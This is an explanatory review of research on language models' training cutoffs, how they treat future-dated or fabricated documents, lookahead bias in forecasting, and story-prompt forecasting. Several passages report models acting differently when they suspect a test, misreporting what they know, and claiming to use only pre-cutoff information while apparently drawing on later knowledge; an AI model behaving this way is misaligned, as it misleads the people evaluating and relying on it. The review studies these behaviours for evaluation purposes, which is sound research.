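# Future-dated context and language models: whether text from beyond the training cutoff is believed, and whether it changes behaviour

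## Training cutoffs, future dates and three ways to read a later document

A large language model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing that ends at some date, called the training cutoff. The developer releases the model some months later, and people then use it for a year or more, so much of what they give it, such as this morning's news, last week's contract or the results of a web search, is newer than its training data. This gap also lets someone write a false document, date it after the cutoff, and observe how the model responds. Researchers want to know whether models treat such documents as real, and whether an invented future can change how they behave.

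### What the weights hold and what the prompt adds

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The developer's software shows the model part of a passage and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world, because such information helps with prediction. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trained model predicting "was" after the words "In 1960 there". The model learns this from its training text, which uses the past tense for 1960 and mostly the future tense for years after the text ends. The year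 at which the model's predicted verb switches from past to future tense can therefore serve as a rough measure of its cutoff.

This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers then post-train it on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and declines some requests. Every commercial chatbot is post-trained. In OLMo 2, an open model family, van Adrichem and colleagues traced the tense pattern to the first stage and found that a stable answer to "what year is it?" appeared only with post-training.

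A model's weights normally don't change after training, so new information reaches it through the prompt. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, including the user's question, any attached documents and often a system prompt with standing instructions from the operator. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude.ai apparently told a model with a cutoff of November 2024 that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, a fact the model would not have without that sentence in its prompt.

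Models accept a false passage more readily when their weights hold no information about the event it describes. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked models about news events, first with no supporting text and then with a passage that argued for a false answer. On events after their training cutoffs, six models answered between 1.3 and 10 percent of questions correctly without the passage. When given the passage and told to use both it and their own knowledge to give the answer they believed correct, they gave the false answer 72 to 94 percent of the time. On events before the cutoff, the five models tested gave the false answer 34 to 82 percent of the time, and each did so less often than on later events.

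### The cutoff is several dates

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or no text. Most developers publish this date, which is called the stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that best fits the model's predictions. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia pages and measured how probable each version was under a given model. The RedPajama model fitted versions from 2019 best, although its training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two causes. Fresh crawls of the web contain many old copies of pages, and deduplication software misses near-identical copies, so old versions accumulate. Others have since used "effective cutoff" more broadly, for the date at which a model's measured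 knowledge runs out.

Some developers publish more than one date. Anthropic's *Models overview* separates a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, from a "training data cutoff". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were January and July 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic listed June 2026 for all four of its current models. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data ends in September 2025 and its post-training data in May 2026, while DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff.

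In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared the cutoff the developer stated, the cutoff the model gave when asked, and the cutoff they measured, to see how far the three can differ. To measure it, they used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, picked by hand so that nobody could have known the answers beforehand. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for the dates at which the scores dropped.

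| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
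| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | none | July 2024 | July 2024 |

The three dates agree more closely for GPT-4o than for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published, where they span almost three years. Even the developer's date for gpt-oss-120b is slightly uncertain, as *Beyond Passing Tests* and *Re-Search* (2026) both give it as June 2024. Models' own answers seem to be the least useful of the three dates. gpt-oss-120b's answer, September 2021, is also the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5, so the model may just be repeating what earlier chatbots wrote about themselves, though nobody has shown this.

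For models with two measured dates in the table, knowledge declined in steps. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suspect a first round of training that ended in early 2023 and a smaller update later. The decline may also be partly because people keep writing about an event for years, so any collection of text covers its own last months poorly.

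The measured date may also be wrong, because a post-trained model may decline to answer questions about events that its weights do cover. The drop would then mark where the refusals start. Paleka and colleagues describe a possible example with GPT-4o. When they asked it when Biden met Xi in 2023, it said it knew of no such meeting. When a system prompt set its stated cutoff to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that the press was already discussing a visit in October, so the model could have guessed.

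The result also depends on subject matter. Llama 3.3 70B stayed accurate on general news into 2023, but in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy on US economic and financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021. A stated cutoff can also be too early. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models on financial facts month by month. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and GPT-5.6 Sol were both least accurate on facts from June 2026, although their stated cutoffs were 30 April and 16 February respectively.

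A document dated a month or two after the stated cutoff may contain nothing new to the model. Paleka and colleagues point out that the release date is the only firm upper limit on what the weights can hold. An experiment on the effects of a future date needs a gap much wider than two months between the stated cutoff and the document's date.

### A new date and new content

Machine learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from the data used to train the system. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on such inputs. For example, a program that learned to spot pedestrians from daytime photographs generalises in this way if it can still spot them at night.

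A later document can lie outside a model's training data because of its date, its content, or both. Pęzik and colleagues rejected the question "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?" because the holiday always falls on 5 May, so a model with no text from 2021 can still answer it. A question about who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 met their standard because earlier text doesn't contain the answer. Conversely, a diary from 1890 found in an attic has a familiar date but may describe events missing from the training data.

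Training data also includes references to years after the cutoff. Text from 2023 often mentions 2025, in bond maturities, climate targets, election calendars and science fiction. But the data lacks text by people living in 2025 who treated it as the present.

### An invented law and a real product

Take GPT-4o, with its three matching dates of October 2023, and suppose that somebody pastes this invented news item into its prompt:

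> OTTAWA, 15 October 2025. Parliament today passed the AI Audit Act. From April 2027, any company that offers a large AI model in Canada must first let a licensed auditor inspect it.

Canada passed no such law. The item is a future-dated document, meaning its date falls after the model's cutoff. It is also fabricated future context, since its author made it up to influence the model. For a newer model, the date would be later to keep the gap at two years.

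A real item with the same date is Anthropic's release of a model named Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025. This is as new to GPT-4o as the invented audit law, because the date is two years after its training data ended and no product of that name existed then. A person with a search engine could tell the real item from the invented one within a minute. Without a search tool, GPT-4o can judge them only by plausibility and style, and the invented one may well do better on both. Governments were already drafting AI laws in 2023, while "Haiku 4.5" is an odd name for software.

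There are three ways for the model to account for the audit item, and its answers depend on which of them it leans towards.

The model can accept the item as real text from October 2025. Ordinary use supports this reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out eight months after the date up to which Anthropic calls its knowledge reliable, so even its first users were using it after that date.

A model can read a later document as fiction or as a scenario written before the cutoff, such as a short story, a planning exercise or a forecast in the form of a news report. A base model has some grounds for this reading, because nearly every text in its training data with a date past the cutoff came from someone imagining that date. A probability argument for disbelief starts from this fact.

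The model can also take the item for something made for it, as a trick or a test. This is correct for the audit law. Lai and Huang's false passages, which Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote in the style of news, were of the same kind. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested.

Suppose a user now asks whether a Canadian start-up should set money aside for an audit in 2027. A model that treats the item as real will advise it to. One that treats it as fiction will probably say that no such duty exists, unless it plays along with the story. One that suspects a test could give any answer, including the one it thinks the tester expects. If the model advises setting money aside, an experimenter can therefore rarely tell from that answer alone whether it believed the item or disbelieved it and went along anyway. A blanket policy doesn't help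 the model either. Trusting every later document makes it right about Claude Haiku 4.5 but wrong about the audit law, and distrusting them all has the opposite result.

### Reasoning, belief, action and report

Experiments on later documents address at least four different questions, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

- Can the model reason about the later date?
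- Does it believe the document?
- Does it act on it?
- Does it say so?

Of the three readings, reasoning from the document requires the least of a model. If the act passed in October 2025 and applies from April 2027, companies have about eighteen months to prepare. A model can work that out while treating the whole item as fiction, just as a reader can work out the age of a character in a novel.

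A workable definition of belief for a language model is that it relies on a document's claim when it answers other questions, including ones that never mention the document. The high adoption rates in *FutureBench* don't show this, because a model that repeats a passage may only be doing reading comprehension. The rates also depend on the wording of the instructions. When Lai and Huang told models to check the passage's reliability and then answer from it or abstain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption of false answers on post-cutoff events fell from 72 to 61 percent, almost entirely because it abstained more often. With the same instruction, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 81 to 94 percent. These opposite shifts more likely reflect differences in how the two models follow instructions than opposite changes in how credulous they are.

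Action can only be tested in a setting where the model can do something. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's compliance calendar might book an auditor for early 2027 or leave the calendar unchanged. *FutureBench* and the cutoff benchmarks only collect answers, so they don't test action.

Models' claims about their own knowledge can be unreliable. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answered questions about 61 percent of the facts it claimed not to know, whereas guessing would have got about 27 percent. When they told it to assume an earlier date, the share of outcomes it said it already knew fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed. Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-6 Astra. It scored 54 percent on four-option questions about January to September 2026 when it had to pick an answer, but chose "I don't know" 96 percent of the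 time when the instructions allowed that.

Both results concern facts stored in the model's weights, so applying them to a document in the prompt is an inference. If they do apply, GPT-4o could write that it cannot confirm the AI Audit Act and still include the audit in the start-up's budget.

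## What year a model takes it to be, and whether a prompt can change it

GPT-4o may treat an item dated October 2025 as news or as a forecast, depending partly on which year it takes to be the present. The simplest way to find out that year is to ask the model, and another is to find the year at which its verbs switch from past to future. Van Adrichem and colleagues published both kinds of measurement in August 2026. In a finished chat model, the two agree to within about a year, but a prompt that changes the year the model states often doesn't change the year at which its verbs switch.

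### Two measures of the present

For the grammatical measure, van Adrichem and colleagues gave a model the words "In [year] there" and read off the probability of each possible next word, for one year after another. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as future. The present tense goes with the future because "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". These five words took over 90 percent of the probability, on average, in every base model they tested. The associative year is the first year at which the future outweighs the past:

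> associative year = the smallest y for which P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will) after "In y there"

If a model assigns the past forms a probability of 60 percent for 2022 and 40 percent for 2023, with the remaining probability on the other three words, its associative year is 2023.

Across 13 base models, this year missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year in four models, missed by one year in seven and by two years in the other two. All but one of the misses were early. A version of the prompt that also names a month missed by slightly less on average (0.75 years), although it gave January 2029 for OLMo 2 7B, five years too late. Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia method missed by 2.71 years on average, but the comparison is a little unfair because that method measures the age of the text, not when the training data ends.

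The associative year follows the training text closely. OLMo 2's developers trained it first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more selective one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs that follow "In [year] there" in samples of both. In these counts, the switch came at 2020 in the web collection and 2024 in the selective one. The associative year of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2022 after the first stage to 2024 after the second.

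The declarative year is the year a model names when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. For base models, they used unfinished sentences instead, such as "Today, the year is". The base version of OLMo 2 1B gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, the post-training step in which a model learns from sample conversations, it answered 2023 every time.

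The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on altered data to find out what the conversations contributed. When they removed every conversation containing a number of 1000 or more, the model's answers still became consistent, but the year was 2021. When they added a constant to all four-digit numbers, the year in its answers shifted by the same amount, to within a year. Learning to follow instructions therefore seems to make the answer stable, while the years in the conversations determine which year the answer is.

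### Attempts to move the year

The easiest way to update a model on the current date is to put it in the system prompt, as many chatbots do. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the sentence "The current year is [target year]" with every year from 1900 to 2250. After ordinary fine-tuning, OLMo 2 1B named the target year 50.7 percent of the time. After fine-tuning in which every conversation began with a similar sentence giving the year as 2023, it named the target year 94.6 percent of the time, with an average error of less than half a year. The same model's associative year matched the target in only 1.7 percent of cases.

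They also tried changing the weights, either by the fine-tuning on shifted years or by weight editing, in which software finds and changes a small set of weights so that the model gives a chosen output for a chosen kind of sentence. The table shows OLMo 2 1B's associative year after each attempt, for eight targets.

| Target year | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Weight edit aimed at tense |
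|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

None of the methods reliably moved both the stated year and the associative year. Only the weight edit moved the tenses over the whole range, but it left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. A separate edit aimed at the sentence "The current year is" set the stated year correctly for all eight targets but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023.

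In the fine-tuning column, the associative years for 2041 and 2058 are close to their targets, but they record only the first switch from past to future tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues also used cross-entropy to score how well the tenses fitted the target over all years from 1900 to 2250, where 0 is a perfect fit. A model that gave the two tenses equal odds in every year would score about 0.69, if the logarithm is natural. The models fine-tuned towards 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, so they must have strongly favoured the wrong tense for many years. The weight edit aimed at tense never scored above 0.10.

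OLMo 2 1B is a very small model, and the 1.7 percent result doesn't hold for all other models. The researchers repeated the system-prompt test on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family. Each figure is the share of the 351 target years that a measure matched exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
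| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size doesn't explain much here. Gemma 3 27B named the target year far less often than the 12B model did, and in two of the smaller models the prompt changed the tenses more often than it changed the stated year. The best associative result was 53.3 percent, or 187 target years, for Qwen 3.5 27B. Most of those years must be decades from its cutoff, so a sentence in the prompt can shift the tenses a long way in at least one model. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the much larger commercial models behave.

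### Why the tenses resist, and what they say about belief

Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for an explanation in OLMo 2 7B's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. They searched for a single direction in these activations that encodes whether a year is past or future. To test a candidate, they ran the model on one prompt, such as "In 1960, there", and replaced the value along that direction with the value from another prompt, such as "In 2040, there". If the direction encodes this information, the model should now continue with a future-tense verb.

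They found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction gave the expected tense in only 14 percent of cases, the share of pairs whose tenses already matched. The swap also worked with values from sums such as "100 + 200 + 1876 is", more than 90 percent of the time in some early layers. The model apparently assigns a tense to anything that looks like a year, much as it produces "Paris" for the capital of France. If so, it looks up the tense of 2035 directly and doesn't need to compare 2035 with a stored present, which would explain why changing the stated present has so little effect. This last step is an inference, and the 53.3 percent for Qwen 3.5 27B suggests that it won't hold for every model.

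The researchers found no comparable location for the declarative year. When they switched off parts of the network, the parts that affected the answer varied between similar prompts, such as "What is the current year?" and "Current year:". The largest effect often came from the first token of the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time.

When a sentence opening described an event without giving its year, however, the OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even for future events. One such opening was "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. The researchers also asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent Nobel Peace Prize winner. Base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff 4 percent of the time and an older one 81 percent of the time. Fine-tuned models declined to answer 54 percent of the time and gave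 the current answer 25 percent of the time. A model can therefore name 2023 as the present, switch tenses at 2023 and still give a prize winner from years earlier.

None of this measures belief very well. A model told that the year is 2041 may still write "In 2035 there will", but that could be a grammatical habit. The tense task does test belief indirectly, as a good test should, but it covers only one construction. A stronger test would ask for something that depends on the date, such as whether a passport issued in 2029 is still valid. A model can pass the declarative task without believing the date, by copying the year from its prompt. The task doesn't rule out disbelief either, since some chatbots have denied in conversation that the date they were given was real.

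The choice of target years also limits the result. People mostly use a model within a few years of its cutoff, but nearly all of the 351 targets are decades or centuries away from it. For OLMo 2 1B, 1.7 percent is six target years. All six must be among the twelve targets from 2019 to 2030, because the associative year stayed in that range under every prompt, so the success rate within the range is half. Some of the six may be coincidences, since a prompt naming 2058 also moved the associative year to 2030. Still, 1.7 percent probably understates the success rate for dates two or three years after the cutoff.

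### Telling a model that it is earlier

Most research on changing a model's date by prompt goes in the other direction, mainly because economists want to test forecasts. The usual way to check a forecasting method is to run it on old data and compare its forecasts with what happened. A language model may already have what happened in its weights. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give a definition of the resulting error. Write an outcome as

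> Y = μ + ε

where μ is the best prediction from the information available at the time and ε is the part that nobody could have predicted from it. A forecast made only from that information cannot correlate with ε. Lookahead bias is a covariance between forecast and ε that differs from zero.

Sarkar and Vafa tested whether a model uses later knowledge when asked about an earlier date, choosing outcomes nobody could have foreseen. They gave the model the text of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each firm's risks in 2020. The word "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8 percent of the outputs. They also asked for the winners of US House elections decided by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Such races should be close to coin flips in advance, but the model picked the winner 70 to 80 percent of the time. Telling the model to ignore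 later information did not remove the problem. Removing the dates from the calls did not hide the period, since the year the model inferred from the remaining text had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, examined the instruction itself. Their prompt told a model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it had never learned anything later. They wrote three sets of questions:

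- 675 questions about facts that changed, such as whether Greenland belongs to the European Economic Community, with the cutoff set at 1970.
- 303 words whose meaning changed, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010.
- 689 questions about the consequences of an event that the question doesn't mention. With a cutoff of 2018, for example, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

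For the facts and the consequences, the prompt succeeded if it changed the model's answer from the later one to the earlier one. For the words, it succeeded if the model's definition was closer to the old meaning than it had been without the prompt, which is a generous criterion. Averaged over DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, the prompt succeeded on about 82.5 percent of the facts, 70.0 percent of the words and 19.2 percent of the consequences. The models could mostly give the older answer when asked directly about what they were told to forget, but they mostly failed to remove its effects from other answers.

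The 19.2 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the same prompt on the same sets, but kept only the facts and consequences that every model answered correctly without the prompt. GPT-4o scored 56.7 percent on the consequences when they also counted any changed answer as a success, compared with 14.4 percent in Gao and colleagues' test. On the facts, it scored 64.7 percent, compared with 85.5 percent before. The selection probably explains part of the rise on consequences, because a model that gives the older answer even without the prompt has nothing to change. GPT-4o still did worse on consequences than on facts, but by a much smaller margin.

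Reasoning before answering can help or hurt. In Gao and colleagues' tests, two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 72.3 and 47.8 percent of the consequences, far more than GPT-4o. But when Asai and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to GPT-4o's prompt, the share of consequences on which it chose the correct pre-cutoff answer fell from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. They suspect that writing out the steps brings up later facts the model should ignore. Asking GPT-4o to restate its cutoff in one sentence and then recall a few relevant facts with their years raised the share to 66.4 percent.

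Asai and colleagues also varied the distance between the cutoff and the event. They took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly, set the cutoff between zero and nine years before each, and asked the model whether an event of that name had ever occurred. With the plain prompt, the model correctly answered "no" 67.3 percent of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 74.9 percent when it was nine years earlier. With both recall steps, it did so about 90 percent of the time at every distance. But "no" was the right answer at every cutoff, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "no" would also score well.

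### How often later knowledge leaks

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, introduced a standard measure of these failures, the leakage rate. For questions with a single answer, they first ask the model without a cutoff and keep only the questions it gets right, since it can't leak what it doesn't know. They then ask those questions again with a cutoff set before the event. The leakage rate is the share for which the model still gives the true later answer. For longer outputs, such as a list of facts about a company, they split the text into single claims and count the query as leaked if any claim became checkable only after the cutoff.

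They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, on four tasks. One task asked for the price of a large technology stock a year after the assumed date. An answer counted as leaked if its error was less than 3 percent of the starting price. With only the assumed date in the prompt, GPT-4o leaked 86.6 percent of the time. Adding a sentence that forbade the use of later information reduced this to 7.2 percent. But the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' also grew, from about $72 to about $491. Much of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o making wild guesses, which rarely land near the true price. Gemini's leakage fell from 36.2 to 5.9 percent while its predictions stayed about as close to the analysts' as before, which is better evidence that the instruction worked.

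Another task was to give the exact dates of about 300 unexpected events, such as disasters, when the assumed date was a week, a month or a year before each event.

| Model and prompt | One week | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, assumed date only | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, later information forbidden | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assumed date only | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% |
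| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later information forbidden | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, assumed date only | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, later information forbidden | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

Leakage was highest when the event came just after the assumed date. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble telling which side of a cutoff a nearby event falls on. The wording of the questions may also contribute, because asking on what date something "was" presupposes that it has happened, which contradicts the assumed date. A model that answers may have followed the question's wording rather than the assumed date. In an example in the paper, the assumed date is 28 January 2012 and the question is when the Costa Concordia ran aground. The ship ran aground on 13 January, so a correct answer would not be a leak.

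The extra instruction made little difference on the two tasks with longer outputs. Whatever the prompt, between 10 and 23 percent of requests for facts about a Wikipedia topic produced at least one later fact. Under four of the five prompts, every model leaked on more than 65 percent of requests for notable research papers. Having the model check its own answer lowered that rate to about 40 percent for Claude and Gemini but hardly helped GPT-4o.

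The wording of the prompt also affects leakage. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, compared "Assume today is May 1, 2009" with "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". The second prompt produced less leakage, and it worked better before the question than after it. They conclude that a prompt steers a model towards a period without giving it any way to check whether a particular fact belongs to that period. When they trained two Qwen 2.5 models to criticise answers that broke a cutoff, average leakage fell by 42 and 38 percentage points.

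### Real statistics under a false future date

One of these tests for lookahead bias uses a future date. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked models to forecast US interest rates, inflation and growth. A typical prompt tells the model not to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures in the prompt. It then states that today is 15 May 2005, gives the current interest rate (3.0 percent), growth (3.6 percent) and inflation (3.5 percent), and asks for the interest rate a year later.

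In the first of their two tests, Eliseev and Seleznev send this prompt many times, then send it again with the current date moved far beyond the model's release. The figures and the 2002 cutoff stay the same, so a model that uses only information from before the cutoff should produce the same distribution of forecasts both times. If the distributions differ, the model has probably used information about 2005 and 2006.

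Their second test also moves the cutoff to the date of the original forecast. The model may now use everything it knows up to May 2005 when given the real date, but it has only the figures when given the false one. A difference between the two results can reveal what they call context bias. A model knows far more about the background to a forecast for 2005 than it will about one for next year, so its record on old data overstates how well it will forecast.

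They ran both tests on Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and all three models failed both. A sample response to the 2005 prompt shows why the comparison is necessary. The model said it was relying only on information up to 15 May 2002. It then argued that the Federal Reserve would probably raise rates by a quarter of a point at each of its next eight meetings, which is what happened. The argument is sensible, and nobody could tell from this answer alone whether the model worked out the path of rates or remembered it.

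The first test also shows that a date after the model's release can change a numerical forecast while every statistic stays the same, so the date affects more than the year a model states. The test can't show which of the two dates causes the change. The real date may lead the model to recall 2005, but the false date may also have an effect, for instance if the model assumes that central banks behave differently decades later or treats the whole prompt as hypothetical.

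### From backward shifts to forward ones

A backward shift requires a model to leave out things it learned in training, while a forward shift requires it to accept that things it never learned about have happened. Leakage rates from backward shifts therefore don't apply to forward ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaked on nearly every question about events a week ahead, but this doesn't show whether it would accept a prompt dated 2027, since it has no facts from 2027 to leak. A model that perfectly suppressed everything after 2015 might still take a document from 2027 for fiction.

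The gap between answering direct questions about the date and applying its consequences is more likely to carry over to future dates. Suppose an operator tells GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, that today is 15 October 2025. It will probably give that date when asked, but it may still describe the US election of November 2024 as upcoming, or recommend a software version from 2023 as the latest, because neither question mentions the date. A model given a cutoff of 2018 makes the same kind of mistake when it dates the Tokyo Olympics to 2021, because it fails to apply the date it was given to a question that doesn't point to it. Ding and colleagues' comparison of wordings suggests trying a prompt that spells out what the date implies (for example, that two years of events are missing from the model's knowledge) before asking the question.

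Van Adrichem and colleagues tried earlier and later target years with every method, and the effect of direction was clearest when they fine-tuned on shifted years. All four models trained towards earlier years kept an associative year of 2020, even when the target was 2017. Of the four trained towards later years, three moved to 2029, 2040 and 2050, and only the one aimed at 2223 did not move. One possible reason is that the training text contains far more past-tense sentences about years before 2020 than about years after 2023, so training towards later years has less to overwrite. But all eight are versions of one small model, and two of the three that moved had the poor tense scores described above.

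## Whether models can reason about events after their cutoff

If GPT-4o accepts that today is 15 October 2025, two years after its cutoff, it could try to work out what has happened since. "Predicting the future" can refer to several tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

The simplest way to reason about events after the cutoff is to extrapolate a trend, for example by continuing a series of annual electric car sales for two more years. A different task is to forecast a particular event, for example by estimating how likely it is that the Republican candidate won the US presidential election of November 2024. A third is to write what a later author would write, such as a newspaper report from the week after that election.

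An extrapolation is good if its number is close to the true one, and a model can produce a good one without knowing why sales rise. An event forecast is a probability, and in October 2023 a sensible one for this election was near 50 percent. The newspaper report can't express that probability, because its author knows who won. She also takes for granted events that nobody asks the model to forecast, such as Joe Biden's withdrawal in July 2024. A model with sensible probabilities would still name the wrong winner in about half of its reports, and even a report that names the right winner may say that Biden lost.

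### Oscar winners in invented scenes

*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) describes an early experiment that used story writing to elicit forecasts. In spring 2023, Pham and Cunningham asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which both then had a stated cutoff of September 2021, about events of 2022. A direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. A story prompt gave the same list and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony, ending with the presenter announcing the winner. Two research assistants each ran every prompt 50 times, for a total of 100 trials per prompt. The table shows how often the answer was the actual winner.

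| Award and winner | ChatGPT-3.5, direct | ChatGPT-3.5, story | ChatGPT-4, direct | ChatGPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | mostly Kristen Stewart | mostly Olivia Colman | 13% | 42% |
| Picture (*CODA*) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

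A random guess would be right 20 percent of the time for the acting awards and 10 percent for Best Picture.

Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment rates. Neither model gave any figures when asked directly. In one story prompt, an unnamed economist listed each month's figures in a lecture to students, and these were mostly wrong. In another, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, listed them in a speech in October 2022. ChatGPT-4 did better with the Powell prompt. Its unemployment figures followed the actual decline, and their range included the true rate in every month. Its inflation figures were closer to what American consumers expected at the time, according to the University of Michigan's survey, than to actual inflation. The inflation ranges often included the actual rate, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they were so wide. For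 October 2021, the first month after the cutoff, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 2.5 to 6.25 percent.

In a further version, the prompt mentioned two real events from after the cutoff: Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the Western embargo on Russian oil and gas. In this small test, adding these facts made ChatGPT-4's forecasts of both inflation and unemployment less accurate. Its inflation forecasts fell, although an energy embargo would normally push prices up.

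One possible explanation for the Oscar results is that the models refused to answer direct questions. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged its models from making predictions that people could use for financial advice or gambling, and a request for fiction avoids that. A rough check is to count only the answers that named one person. Asked directly about Best Actor, ChatGPT-3.5 gave no pick 28 times and several names 55 times. The other 17 answers all correctly named Will Smith, while the story prompt was right 80 percent of the time overall. ChatGPT-4 named one person in 26 direct answers, and 19 of those (73 percent) were Smith. That is much closer to its story result than the 19 percent he got across all direct answers. For Best Actress, however, Chastain got only 13 of ChatGPT-4's 59 single-name answers, or 22 percent, compared with 42 percent in the stories. Refusals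 therefore explain most of the difference between direct and story prompts for Best Actor, but only about a third of it for Best Actress.

The second explanation is that the models had seen the results. OpenAI released both models after the March 2022 ceremony. Paleka and colleagues note that a stated cutoff may cover only the first stage of training, and that the user preference data developers collect afterwards can contain newer information. Pham and Cunningham tested for this by asking about facts that no text from before the cutoff could have revealed, including winning lottery numbers and the semi-finalists of the 2022 college basketball tournament. Both models failed to answer these questions with either kind of prompt. The assistants also finished the Oscar trials about a week before OpenAI offered subscribers web search.

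These checks make a large leak unlikely, but they can't exclude a few sentences about the Oscars. Nobody could have been certain of Kotsur's win in September 2021, before any of the season's other major awards. But a model trained on reports of the ceremony should also have named *CODA* as the Best Picture winner. The perfect score may also mean little, since a chat model can consistently repeat a wrong answer, as ChatGPT-3.5 did when its stories gave Kotsur's award to J. K. Simmons 83 percent of the time. The 100 trials measure how consistent a model is, and they cover only five questions about one evening.

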